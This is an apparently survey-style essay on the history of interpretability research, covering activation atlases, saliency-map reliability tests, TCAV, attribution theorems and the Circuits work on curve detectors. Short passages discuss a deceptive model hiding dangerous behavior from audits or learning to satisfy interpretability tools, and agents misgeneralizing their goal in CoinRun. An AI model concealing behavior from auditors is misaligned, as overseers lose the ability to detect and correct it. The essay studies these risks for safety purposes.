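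Casper and colleagues then searched 5,000 pairs of similar classes. For just under a fifth of the pairs, the best picture worked at least half the time. For example, pictures of cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and it treated black and white birds as evidence for killer whales. For 100 pairs of unrelated classes, such as a piece of clothing and a vehicle, only one of 1,000 pictures worked that often. The search can find only features that appear in its collection of pictures, and a person still has to work out what the successful pictures have in common. But it found hundreds of faults without anyone reading a map, which suggests that such faults are common and that the atlas had revealed only a few of them.

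The atlas can also show only activations that occur in the chosen images, at the one position picked from each. Shah saw this as an advantage, because most possible inputs are unlike anything the network was trained on, and a picture of how it handles them would make no sense to people. This is a good argument for ordinary faults, but it is less reassuring for a deceptive model, whose dangerous behavior may appear only in situations missing from the sample. Christiano's argument offers some hope, because the part of the network that would cause the harm should be active on training data too, but somebody would still have to recognize it in the atlas.

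Averaging makes faults harder to find. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each cell combines 400 lists of activations on average, so one unusual list has almost no effect on the picture. The average can also be a list the network never produces. If half the lists in a cell have activations of 4 and 0 for two channels, and the other half have 0 and 4, the average is 2 and 2, and the image will show both features together. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) made the related criticism that flattening hundreds of dimensions into two changes which activations are neighbors, so averaging on the flat map may introduce errors. Their tool groups the activations before flattening them.

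Carter and colleagues had tried this alternative, grouping the activations directly in several ways. The averages would have been closer to activations that the network really produces, but the resulting images looked worse and were harder to interpret, so they kept the flat map. That was reasonable for a tool meant for exploration, but an auditor would need some evidence that the clearer picture is also more accurate.

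Atlases were also poorly suited to audits during development. Carter and colleagues said they were inadequate for improving a model step by step, because similar features appear in different places on the maps of different layers and atlases of slightly different models are hard to compare. The maps also do not show how detectors combine, so they are little help in predicting what the network will do with a new combination.

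### A coin at the end of the level

In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* applied the methods of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* to a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the end of each level. The network also estimates its own chance of success. The researchers used matrix factorization to find groups of neurons that detect objects in the game, and attribution to show how each object affects the estimate.

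Feature visualization produced only clouds of color on this network, so the researchers used images from the game to show what each group detects. The groups were much easier to interpret when the network had trained on many different levels. Two researchers judged about 20 percent of the features interpretable for networks trained on 100 levels, and about 84 percent for networks trained on 100,000. They called these ratings subjective and noisy.

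The interface helped the researchers explain individual mistakes. At one point the estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent because the network had mistaken a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. They also checked their understanding by changing the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws, one of the obstacles. The share of levels in which it died on a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while its other failures hardly changed. This is better evidence than a convincing picture, because they predicted what the change would do and then measured it. But when they left the weights alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent died on them in 32 percent of levels. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface had not shown.

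The interface also showed the coin contributing to a higher estimate of success, so a reader could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* tested agents trained on CoinRun by moving the coin to random places. They generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, and the agent studied in 2020 turned out to do the same. During training the coin had always been at the end, so the activations from those levels gave little indication of whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

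## Did the explanations of the time describe the networks truly?

While Olah and colleagues were building their interfaces, other researchers argued about what an explanation should achieve and tested whether the popular ones were faithful. Most of the tests concerned attribution, which the interfaces also relied on.

### Different aims under one name

Lipton argued in 2016 that people wanted interpretability for several largely unrelated reasons. Some wanted to trust a model, learn about causes in the world, or know whether a model would still work when circumstances changed. Others wanted useful information for a decision, or evidence that a decision was fair.

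Each aim of interpretability calls for different evidence. If trust only means confidence that a model performs well, an accuracy score is enough. A doctor may benefit from seeing similar past cases, even if they don't show how the model reached its diagnosis. Someone checking for discrimination needs to know what the decision depended on. Lipton thought that in each case, training optimizes something different from what people want when they use the model.

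An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. Lipton compared this to college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Lipton wanted anyone who claims a model is interpretable to say in what sense, and to show that the explanation achieves its purpose.

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation to replace what they described as a "you'll know it when you see it" standard:

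- In application-grounded evaluation, experts do a real task, such as diagnosing patients, with the help of the explanation. The baseline is how much an explanation from another person would help.
- In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output or saying what change to the input would alter it.
- In functionally-grounded evaluation, nobody is asked anything. Researchers measure a proxy, such as how few features a model uses, and this makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy.

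The later experiments on whether feature visualizations help people predict activations belong to the second level. At all three levels, an explanation can do well because it is clear or convenient, so researchers need to test faithfulness separately.

### Three tests of saliency maps

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that make identical decisions. Both classify handwritten digits, but the first receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the second from −1 to 0. The second network's first layer has different constants, which cancel this difference. All the weights are the same, so a faithful saliency method should produce the same map for both networks.

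The neuron from the first section shows how attributions can mislead. Its weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.4, and its inputs are 2, 1 and 3. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives attributions of 1, −1 and 1.2. Subtracting 1 from every input and adding a constant of −0.1 to the neuron leaves its output at 1.2 but changes the attributions to 0.5, 0 and 0.8. The second input now appears not to matter, although its weight is still −1.

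In the experiment, plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, and gradient times input did not. The result for integrated gradients, a popular method, depended on a choice the user makes. This method compares the input x with a baseline b, such as a black image:

attribution = (x − b) × average gradient on the straight path from b to x

Integrated gradients produced matching maps for the two networks when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was all zeros, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, and none of the baselines they tried produced matching maps.

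A defender of integrated gradients could reply that a pixel is important only relative to a baseline. If the baseline shifts with the data, the attributions stay the same. But then an attribution map means little unless its reader knows the baseline and has a reason to accept it.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and altered 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. People could not see the difference, and the network's label stayed the same. Yet even after random changes of this size, on average less than 30 percent of the 1,000 pixels originally rated most important were still in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disrupt the explanation altered it much more, and in one example moved its focus from a trailer truck to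 a cloud above it.

The researchers did not conclude that the methods were broken. A gradient describes how the network responds to tiny changes around one particular picture, and it may do so correctly for both pictures. In that case the network itself is fragile. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) similarly warns that common measures of robustness can unfairly penalize an attribution for changing. Whether the method or the network is at fault, such a map is a problem for a doctor who uses it to decide where to take a biopsy.

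In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output down to the first layer, until nothing the network had learned was left. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, changed. Maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, showed no change.

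"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) also reports a second test, in which networks memorized training images with shuffled labels, reaching more than 95 percent accuracy on those images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of each digit, even though the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. A map that traces the outline of a bird seems right to people because they know the picture shows a bird. When the researchers randomized the network's weights, the signs of the values produced by integrated gradients no longer matched the original, but the bird remained visible because the method's formula multiplies by the picture.

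| Method | Constant added to the input | Tiny changes to the picture | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map stays the same | map changes a lot | map changes |
| Gradient times input | map changes | not tested | signs change, picture still visible |
| Integrated gradients | depends on the baseline | map changes, but this method was the hardest to attack | signs change, picture still visible |
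| Guided BackProp | map stays the same | not tested | map stays the same |

A faithful map should stay the same in the first test and change in the last. Guided BackProp and plain gradients both pass the first test because they calculate their maps from the weights, which are identical in the two networks. A method can therefore pass the first test and still fail the last.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges this verdict, reporting that the results of the randomization tests depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed the tests. When a picture contains only one object, a map that highlights it looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. The original tests can therefore reject a method too readily, but a user with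 ordinary photographs still could not tell a trained network from a random one by looking at the map.

These experiments do not count directly against feature visualization. It starts from noise, so it cannot simply reproduce the outline of a photograph, and an attacker has no picture to alter. But Adebayo and colleagues' broader finding, that people cannot judge an explanation by its looks, applies here too, because researchers judged feature visualizations mostly by their looks until 2020. Geirhos and colleagues later showed that feature visualization can also be fooled, by altering the network instead of the picture.

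### Do the neurons that are easy to interpret matter most?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, raised an objection that applies to feature visualization directly. Researchers liked to show neurons that responded to one recognizable thing. The DeepMind team wanted to know whether a network needed those neurons more than others. For each neuron or channel they calculated

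selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activation for the class that activates it most and r is its average for all other classes. A channel that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. One that responds only to cats scores 1. They then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network became.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective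 neurons, or generating images that activate them, may be misleading.

However, the experiment measured selectivity for classes, and a neuron can be easy to understand without favoring any class. A curve detector helps to recognize cups, wheels and snakes, so it would score low for class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features. Their results therefore don't show that interpretable neurons are unimportant, only that an auditor cannot assume that the neurons with the most obvious meanings account for most of what the network does.

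To measure whether a neuron responds to a feature, someone first has to define the feature. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had done this with their collection of images labeled pixel by pixel. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and compared these with the places where people had marked a concept, such as "lamp":

score = area in both / area in either

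They called a channel a detector for the concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of the same size need to share only about 8 percent of their pixels to reach it. But using the same threshold for every network let them compare the networks, and the ranking stayed the same when they changed the threshold.

They used this measure in their experiment with mixtures of channels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, the mixtures detected 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the original 256 channels. This is good evidence that individual channels are more meaningful than random directions, but it doesn't show whether better directions exist.

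Bau and colleagues also asked people to check their labels. Among channels in that layer that people could interpret, raters thought the automatic label fitted 71 percent of the time, and labels written by people 91 percent. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, partly because the collection had few suitable names for simple patterns.

The method can miss features that nobody has labeled. It also gives each channel only its best-matching label, so a channel like 4e:55 could pass as a cat detector. Like feature visualization, it uses only the strongest activations, so it reveals little about what a channel does the rest of the time.

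The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), links the number of interpretable units in a network to how useful its features are for other tasks. This seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues' results, but they pointed out that Bau and colleagues had counted interpretable units in networks of different sizes. A larger network may have more of them simply because it has more units.

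### Testing for a chosen concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users choose the concept themselves. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's idea of a zebra, a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and this gives a direction v that points towards "striped". For each photograph of a zebra, the method then calculates

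sensitivity = gradient of the zebra score · v

The sensitivity is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

Any set of pictures produces a direction, but that direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This removed a misleading result in which dots had seemed important for zebras.

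With only 30 pictures per concept, the method confirmed that arms mattered to InceptionV1's class "dumbbell", as the images in *Inceptionism* had suggested. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For a network that grades eye disease caused by diabetes, the method gave a high score for mild cases to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, so the score pointed to a plausible cause of that error.

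Kim and colleagues also built a test for which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the object or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty online workers tried to answer the same question from saliency maps and were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

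This is stronger evidence than a set of convincing pictures, because the researchers knew roughly what the right answer was. But the user has to think of the concept first, so the method works well for checking a suspicion, such as a bias about sex or race, and much less well for finding a fault nobody has thought of.

### Is interpretability necessary?

Some researchers doubted that interpretability was needed. On December 7, 2017, a symposium at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included a debate on whether machine learning needed it. NIPS (2017) lists Yann LeCun, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana as participants. LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who led AI research at Facebook, took the negative side, according to *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Simard and Caruana had helped organize the symposium, whose proceedings appeared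 as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

Caruana had led the work on the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. In a later talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana argued that in healthcare people need to understand, check and edit a model before they can trust it. Caruana accepted that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand, and concluded that this limits the accuracy of the models hospitals can safely use. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of mail sorting suggests that whether people need to understand a model depends on the task.

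In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further than Caruana and argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. If an explanation agreed with the black box in every case, it would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its user does not know which.

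Rudin also disputed that making a model interpretable usually makes it less accurate, at least when the inputs already mean something to people. A few rules about age, sex and previous offenses were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts, at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, criticizes reviews of the field for repeatedly confusing the explanation of a black box with the design of an interpretable model.

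The main counterarguments predated Rudin's paper. Kim and colleagues had pointed out that switching models is a burden for people who already have one that works well. Lipton had argued that simple models often match neural networks only after experts have heavily processed the inputs, which makes the inputs hard to understand. Even a readable weight can be misleading, because in a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

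Safety researchers faced a further difficulty because the systems they worried about were going to be neural networks, and no short list of rules could recognize a dog from its pixels. For images, Rudin designed neural networks with interpretable parts, and Guide Labs has since taken the same approach with language models. This helps developers who are choosing a design, but not an auditor who has to examine an ordinary network.

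Rudin's objection only partly applies to Olah's hope of turning a network into readable code, because the code could be as long as the Linux kernel. It would have to be easier to read than the network, but it could be just as complex. The objection is much stronger against a saliency map, which reduces millions of calculations to one picture.

### Attribution since then

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) made the case against some attribution methods more general, with a proof about methods that are complete and linear, two properties that people had considered advantages. A complete method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. A linear method treats each feature separately if the model does. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely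 used method that divides the output among the features with a formula from game theory.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone, giving 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.6 at one applicant's actual income. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.4, the difference between the two scores. The attribution is 0.4 whether the score is still rising at the applicant's income or has already peaked and is falling, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning more would raise the score.

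Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any example and any feature, provided the model is flexible enough, as neural networks generally are. Suppose a user relies on the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near an example. In the worst case,

rate of correct "yes" answers + rate of correct "no" answers ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. Real networks might still be better behaved than the worst case, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

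The image experiments treated single pixels as features, which Olah and colleagues had already considered a poor choice. The theorem does not cover the formula in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, activation times gradient, because that formula is not complete in general. The theorem also does not apply to feature visualization, since that method does not divide an output among its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues advised stating the question precisely and then running the model many times with different inputs, which can answer it directly.

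Other proofs concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attribution to whole groups can work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and credit limit carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely on income and an equally good one on credit limit. This matters most to someone who expects an explanation to still hold after retraining, but an auditor with one fixed network can still ask which of the two features it uses.

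Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. A common test replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest and checks how far the network's score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the replacement, which might be noise or a plausible filling. One remedy is to retrain the network after replacing the pixels. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study using breast scans, several methods did about as well as a random ranking in an early test of this kind. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Some measures are also biased by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods, whose attributions always add up to the change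 in output, automatically pass a test that checks for this.

Researchers now also apply attribution to the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models, which should be better units for attribution than pixels. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the attributions of 116 such features with the effects of intervening on them. The correlation with the size of the effect was about 0.26 to 0.28. SHAP and integrated gradients showed no significant correlation with whether a feature pushed the output up or down. An auditor might use such scores to decide which features to examine first, but would have to intervene on a feature to find out what it does.

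## What did the first circuits work claim, and on what evidence?

Knowing what a neuron responds to does not reveal how it computes its response. Chris Olah began investigating this computation in 2018 by studying the weights that lead into individual neurons of InceptionV1. Gabriel Goh then explained several more neurons, and Nick Cammarata extended the work to larger and deeper groups. Olah presented the work in October 2019 at a workshop in Vancouver hosted by the visualization conference IEEE VIS, whose program lists the title as "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks" (IEEE VIS, 2019). Olah and colleagues published the essay *Zoom In* in March 2020.

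The essay opened a series called the Circuits thread. Distill invited short articles about single circuits and critical comments from experts in neighboring fields. Contributors would try to understand InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons and their connections, one neuron at a time. Distill described the thread's contents as early, exploratory research.

### Three speculative claims

Olah and colleagues made three claims:

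1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them, which researchers can study as a small algorithm inside the network.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues added that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. They called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even if it might be false. They also meant the claims as advice on how to study networks.

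### Seven arguments about curves

The main example was a family of neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that seem to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers a different orientation. Researchers already agreed that networks detect edges, and many doubted that they detect ears or faces, so curves were a modest next step. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

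1. Feature visualization for these neurons reliably produces images of curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted curves.
3. The neurons respond to drawn curves near their preferred orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. As the researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron's activation falls and that of the neuron for the next orientation rises.
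5. The weights that lead into the neurons describe a way of detecting curves.
6. Neurons in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as one would expect.
7. Weights that the researchers wrote by hand, following their account of the algorithm, produce similar curve detectors.

Later experiments showed that feature visualization is weak evidence on its own. The case for curve detectors is stronger because it relies on different methods that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Olah and colleagues still acknowledged that a neuron might also respond to some other, rare stimulus.

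### Reading the weights

The preceding layer, mixed3a, contains simpler curve detectors. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of these to a detector in mixed3b, with one weight for the earlier detector's activation at each of 25 neighboring positions. When both detectors prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, with zeros and small negative weights around it. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a search for "tangent curves", in which the later detector responds to short curves that the earlier one has detected running the same way at each point along the arc.

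A simplified grid for an arch might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the early detector outputs 1 wherever it finds a short piece of an arch. An arch in the right place activates it at the five positions where the weight is 2, so the total is 10. If the arch is one row lower, the total is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. But the network runs the same detector at every position, so the copy one row down will find the arch. A straight line along the third row might activate the early detector to only 0.2 in each column, which gives a total of 0.2.

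A second grid holds the weights from the early detector for curves that bend the other way. These weights are negative along the same arc, say −2. A wavy line that activates the first early detector at three points on the arc and the second at two would score 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2, far below the score for an arch.

In the real network, the pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation, so someone who understands one curve detector largely understands them all. The published grids simplify the network slightly by multiplying two successive sets of weights together and ignoring a ReLU between them. The researchers also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

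To check their explanation of the curve detectors, the researchers rebuilt them. In a 2020 talk, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) showed that the rebuilt detectors respond to drawn curves much as the learned ones do, over a range of radii and orientations.

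This is good evidence, since a badly mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have produced working curve detectors. But a different algorithm might respond similarly to drawn curves. Goh's own standard of faithfulness is stricter, because it requires that the replacement not change the whole network's accuracy.

### One neuron in detail

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measured the behavior of the ten curve neurons in mixed3b and studied one of them, 3b:379, most closely. It is active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate it are of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. Attribution to the previous layer showed that the neuron was responding to the clocks' curved edges.

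Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The four labels were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and a curve more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. Images that strongly activated the neuron nearly always showed curves. But strong activations are so rare that most of the images labeled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all.

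Cammarata and colleagues therefore also weighted each activation by its size:

contribution to the neuron's average output = activation × how often it occurs

Images of curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's average output. Two images with an activation of 50 contribute as much to that average as 100 images with an activation of 1.

The researchers thought that the remaining 45 percent came from labeling errors and from noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Using attribution, they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labeled as curves. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves, and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. Labeling errors and noisy images are a plausible explanation, but using the neuron's own attributions to correct the human labels makes a test easier to pass. The 55 percent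 is also based on one neuron and one person's labels.

Some simple drawings of curves activated curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset, and color and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers found the same fragility in other families of neurons.

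The researchers expected to need about a week to understand the curve family of neurons, but spent months on it. This raised the worry that studying the thousands of other neurons would take too long. They replied that a family's main function is usually clear at a glance, and that the months went into details. An auditor may need some of those details, since a rare second function would not be so obvious.

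The family was also incomplete. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of orientations, and neurons that respond to two orientations only partly fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found curve features that fill several gaps and that no single neuron had shown clearly. One of the "double curve" neurons split mainly into two features with one orientation each and a third that still responded to both. The third feature shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at once, which suggests it was a flaw of the method. Gorton presented these results as early examples, not as a systematic survey.

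Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further and argued that InceptionV1 does not have separate curve features. Their method looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones. One group covered every orientation, and its activations formed a continuous loop as a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees. Most of the variation in the loop came from three patterns, which repeat once (59 percent), twice (18 percent) and three times (12 percent) per full turn. The pattern that repeats twice may explain why some of the network's curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

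If Fel and colleagues are right, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features are parts of one continuous object. Neurons that respond to curves would still exist, but the claim that each feature corresponds to a direction would need revising, because the natural unit here has several dimensions.

### Dog heads and cars

A more complicated circuit in InceptionV1 recognizes dogs' heads. Over three layers, it has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and the next layer combines them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

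Suppose the evidence for a left-facing head is 3 and for a right-facing head 1, and each pathway subtracts the other's evidence from its own (these numbers are also invented):

left = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2

right = ReLU(1 − 3) = 0

head = left + right = 2

If the evidence is 2 for both cases, each pathway outputs 0 and so does the head detector. The real circuit is less strict, but it also responds most strongly when only one of the two cases is present.

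The researchers were surprised that training had produced this, because a network could detect heads much more easily by accepting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The weights show that position matters. For example, the neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. More direct connections to the later head detectors bypass the two pathways, so the diagram of the circuit is incomplete. Olah reported a test of part of the circuit, in which the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

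The last circuit shows how some neurons come to respond to unrelated things. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition.

The network had a clean car detector and then mixed the car feature with others, including dogs, so the mixing can't be explained by a failure to learn the difference. The researchers believed that mixing features saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually tell which is present from the combination of active neurons. This works because a layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles.

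### The limits the researchers stated

Superposition made the project harder. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to both cats and cars, and Olah and colleagues called such "polysemantic" neurons a major challenge. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons, but they had no method for doing either.

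They also admitted that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about what a model does. A circuit may involve fewer than a dozen features. They thought that with enough effort, people could break down a statement about a model's behavior into statements about circuits, but they had not done this for any important behavior. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, and about 80 percent of the neurons in the early layers.

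The field also had no agreed objects of study, methods or standards of evidence. Olah and colleagues compared it to the historian Thomas Kuhn's description of science without a paradigm, in which researchers struggle to make progress. Some people wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted experiments with users. Olah and colleagues proposed a third standard, taken from natural science, that claims about a network should be falsifiable by experiment. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

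### The call for falsifiable research

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, thought the field mostly failed to meet this standard. They argued that a striking but unfaithful picture can make people feel they understand a network, and advised researchers to be more skeptical the more intuitive a result feels. They listed *Zoom In* among works with claims based solely on visualization or other qualitative evidence.

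To show how to improve a hypothesis, Leavitt and Morcos started with a very weak one about deep neural networks (DNNs): "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function." They said it can't be tested because "foundation" is too vague. The first claim in *Zoom In*, that features are the "fundamental unit" of neural networks, has the same problem. Leavitt and Morcos also thought that finding neurons that respond to a feature proves little, since the network might not need those neurons.

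They had evidence that it might not. In an earlier study, they had penalized networks during training for having neurons that respond selectively to one class. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. Applying the penalty during training avoids a weakness of experiments that remove neurons from a trained network, which has learned to work with those neurons in place.

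Their example of a strong hypothesis is about curves. If a network needs neurons that respond to curves, removing them should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it most. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing those directions should reduce accuracy more than removing the curve neurons does. Gorton's results make the second possibility more likely for at least some curves.

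The criticism of *Zoom In* is only partly fair. The essay contained few numbers, but the researchers had read the curve algorithm from the weights and rebuilt it by hand, which goes well beyond visualization. *Curve Detectors* added measurements, including some that did not support its argument. The study of selective neurons, like Morcos's earlier one, tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves. But Leavitt and Morcos were right that showing a neuron responds to curves does not show that it is necessary for recognizing round objects, which needs a separate experiment.

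Olah and colleagues expected the objection that their work was too qualitative. They replied that Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, made with an early microscope, were also qualitative and were still the start of a science. Later work on mechanisms has moved toward the falsifiable hypotheses Leavitt and Morcos wanted, though perhaps not far enough. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that this work meets their standard better than other interpretability research does, but describes its hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

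### An organism to study or a tool to build

In the safety agendas, transparency was a means to practical ends, such as overseeing a system or checking a developer's claims. *Zoom In* treats a neural network more like an organism, which researchers study to find out how it works. Olah and colleagues complained that people usually judged interpretability methods by whether they were useful, and less often by whether they led to true statements.

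Olah kept the practical aims. The abstract of his talk on interpretability and safety in MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar* begins with the questions of what neural networks detect and how the detectors fit together. It then turns to a "more practical level" and raises three of the four uses Hubinger had described, leaving out only microscope AI.

The two framings set different standards for success. A biologist who can explain 95 percent of an organ has done very well, but an auditor also has to examine the rest. When AI safety researchers discussed the essay online, one reader worried that the remaining 5 percent of a network could hide deception.

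Another reader replied that researchers could rebuild the 95 percent they understood as a separate, fully transparent program and measure how much worse it performed. That measurement would be useful but, like Goh's standard, could miss a rare behavior. A third reader thought that something as important as deception was unlikely to be hidden by chance, so it would stay hidden only if the model was concealing it. On this view, if developers used their tools to steer training away from deception early enough, the model would never start to conceal anything. This depends on the tools working before the model becomes deceptive, and on training not simply teaching the model to satisfy the tools.

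Studying networks the way biologists study organisms also has an advantage for safety. Nobody knew in 2020 which facts about a network an auditor would eventually need, but a true account of a circuit remains true whatever people later use it for. However, the researchers chose circuits that were tractable, so we can infer little from their progress about the parts of a network that an auditor would most want to understand.

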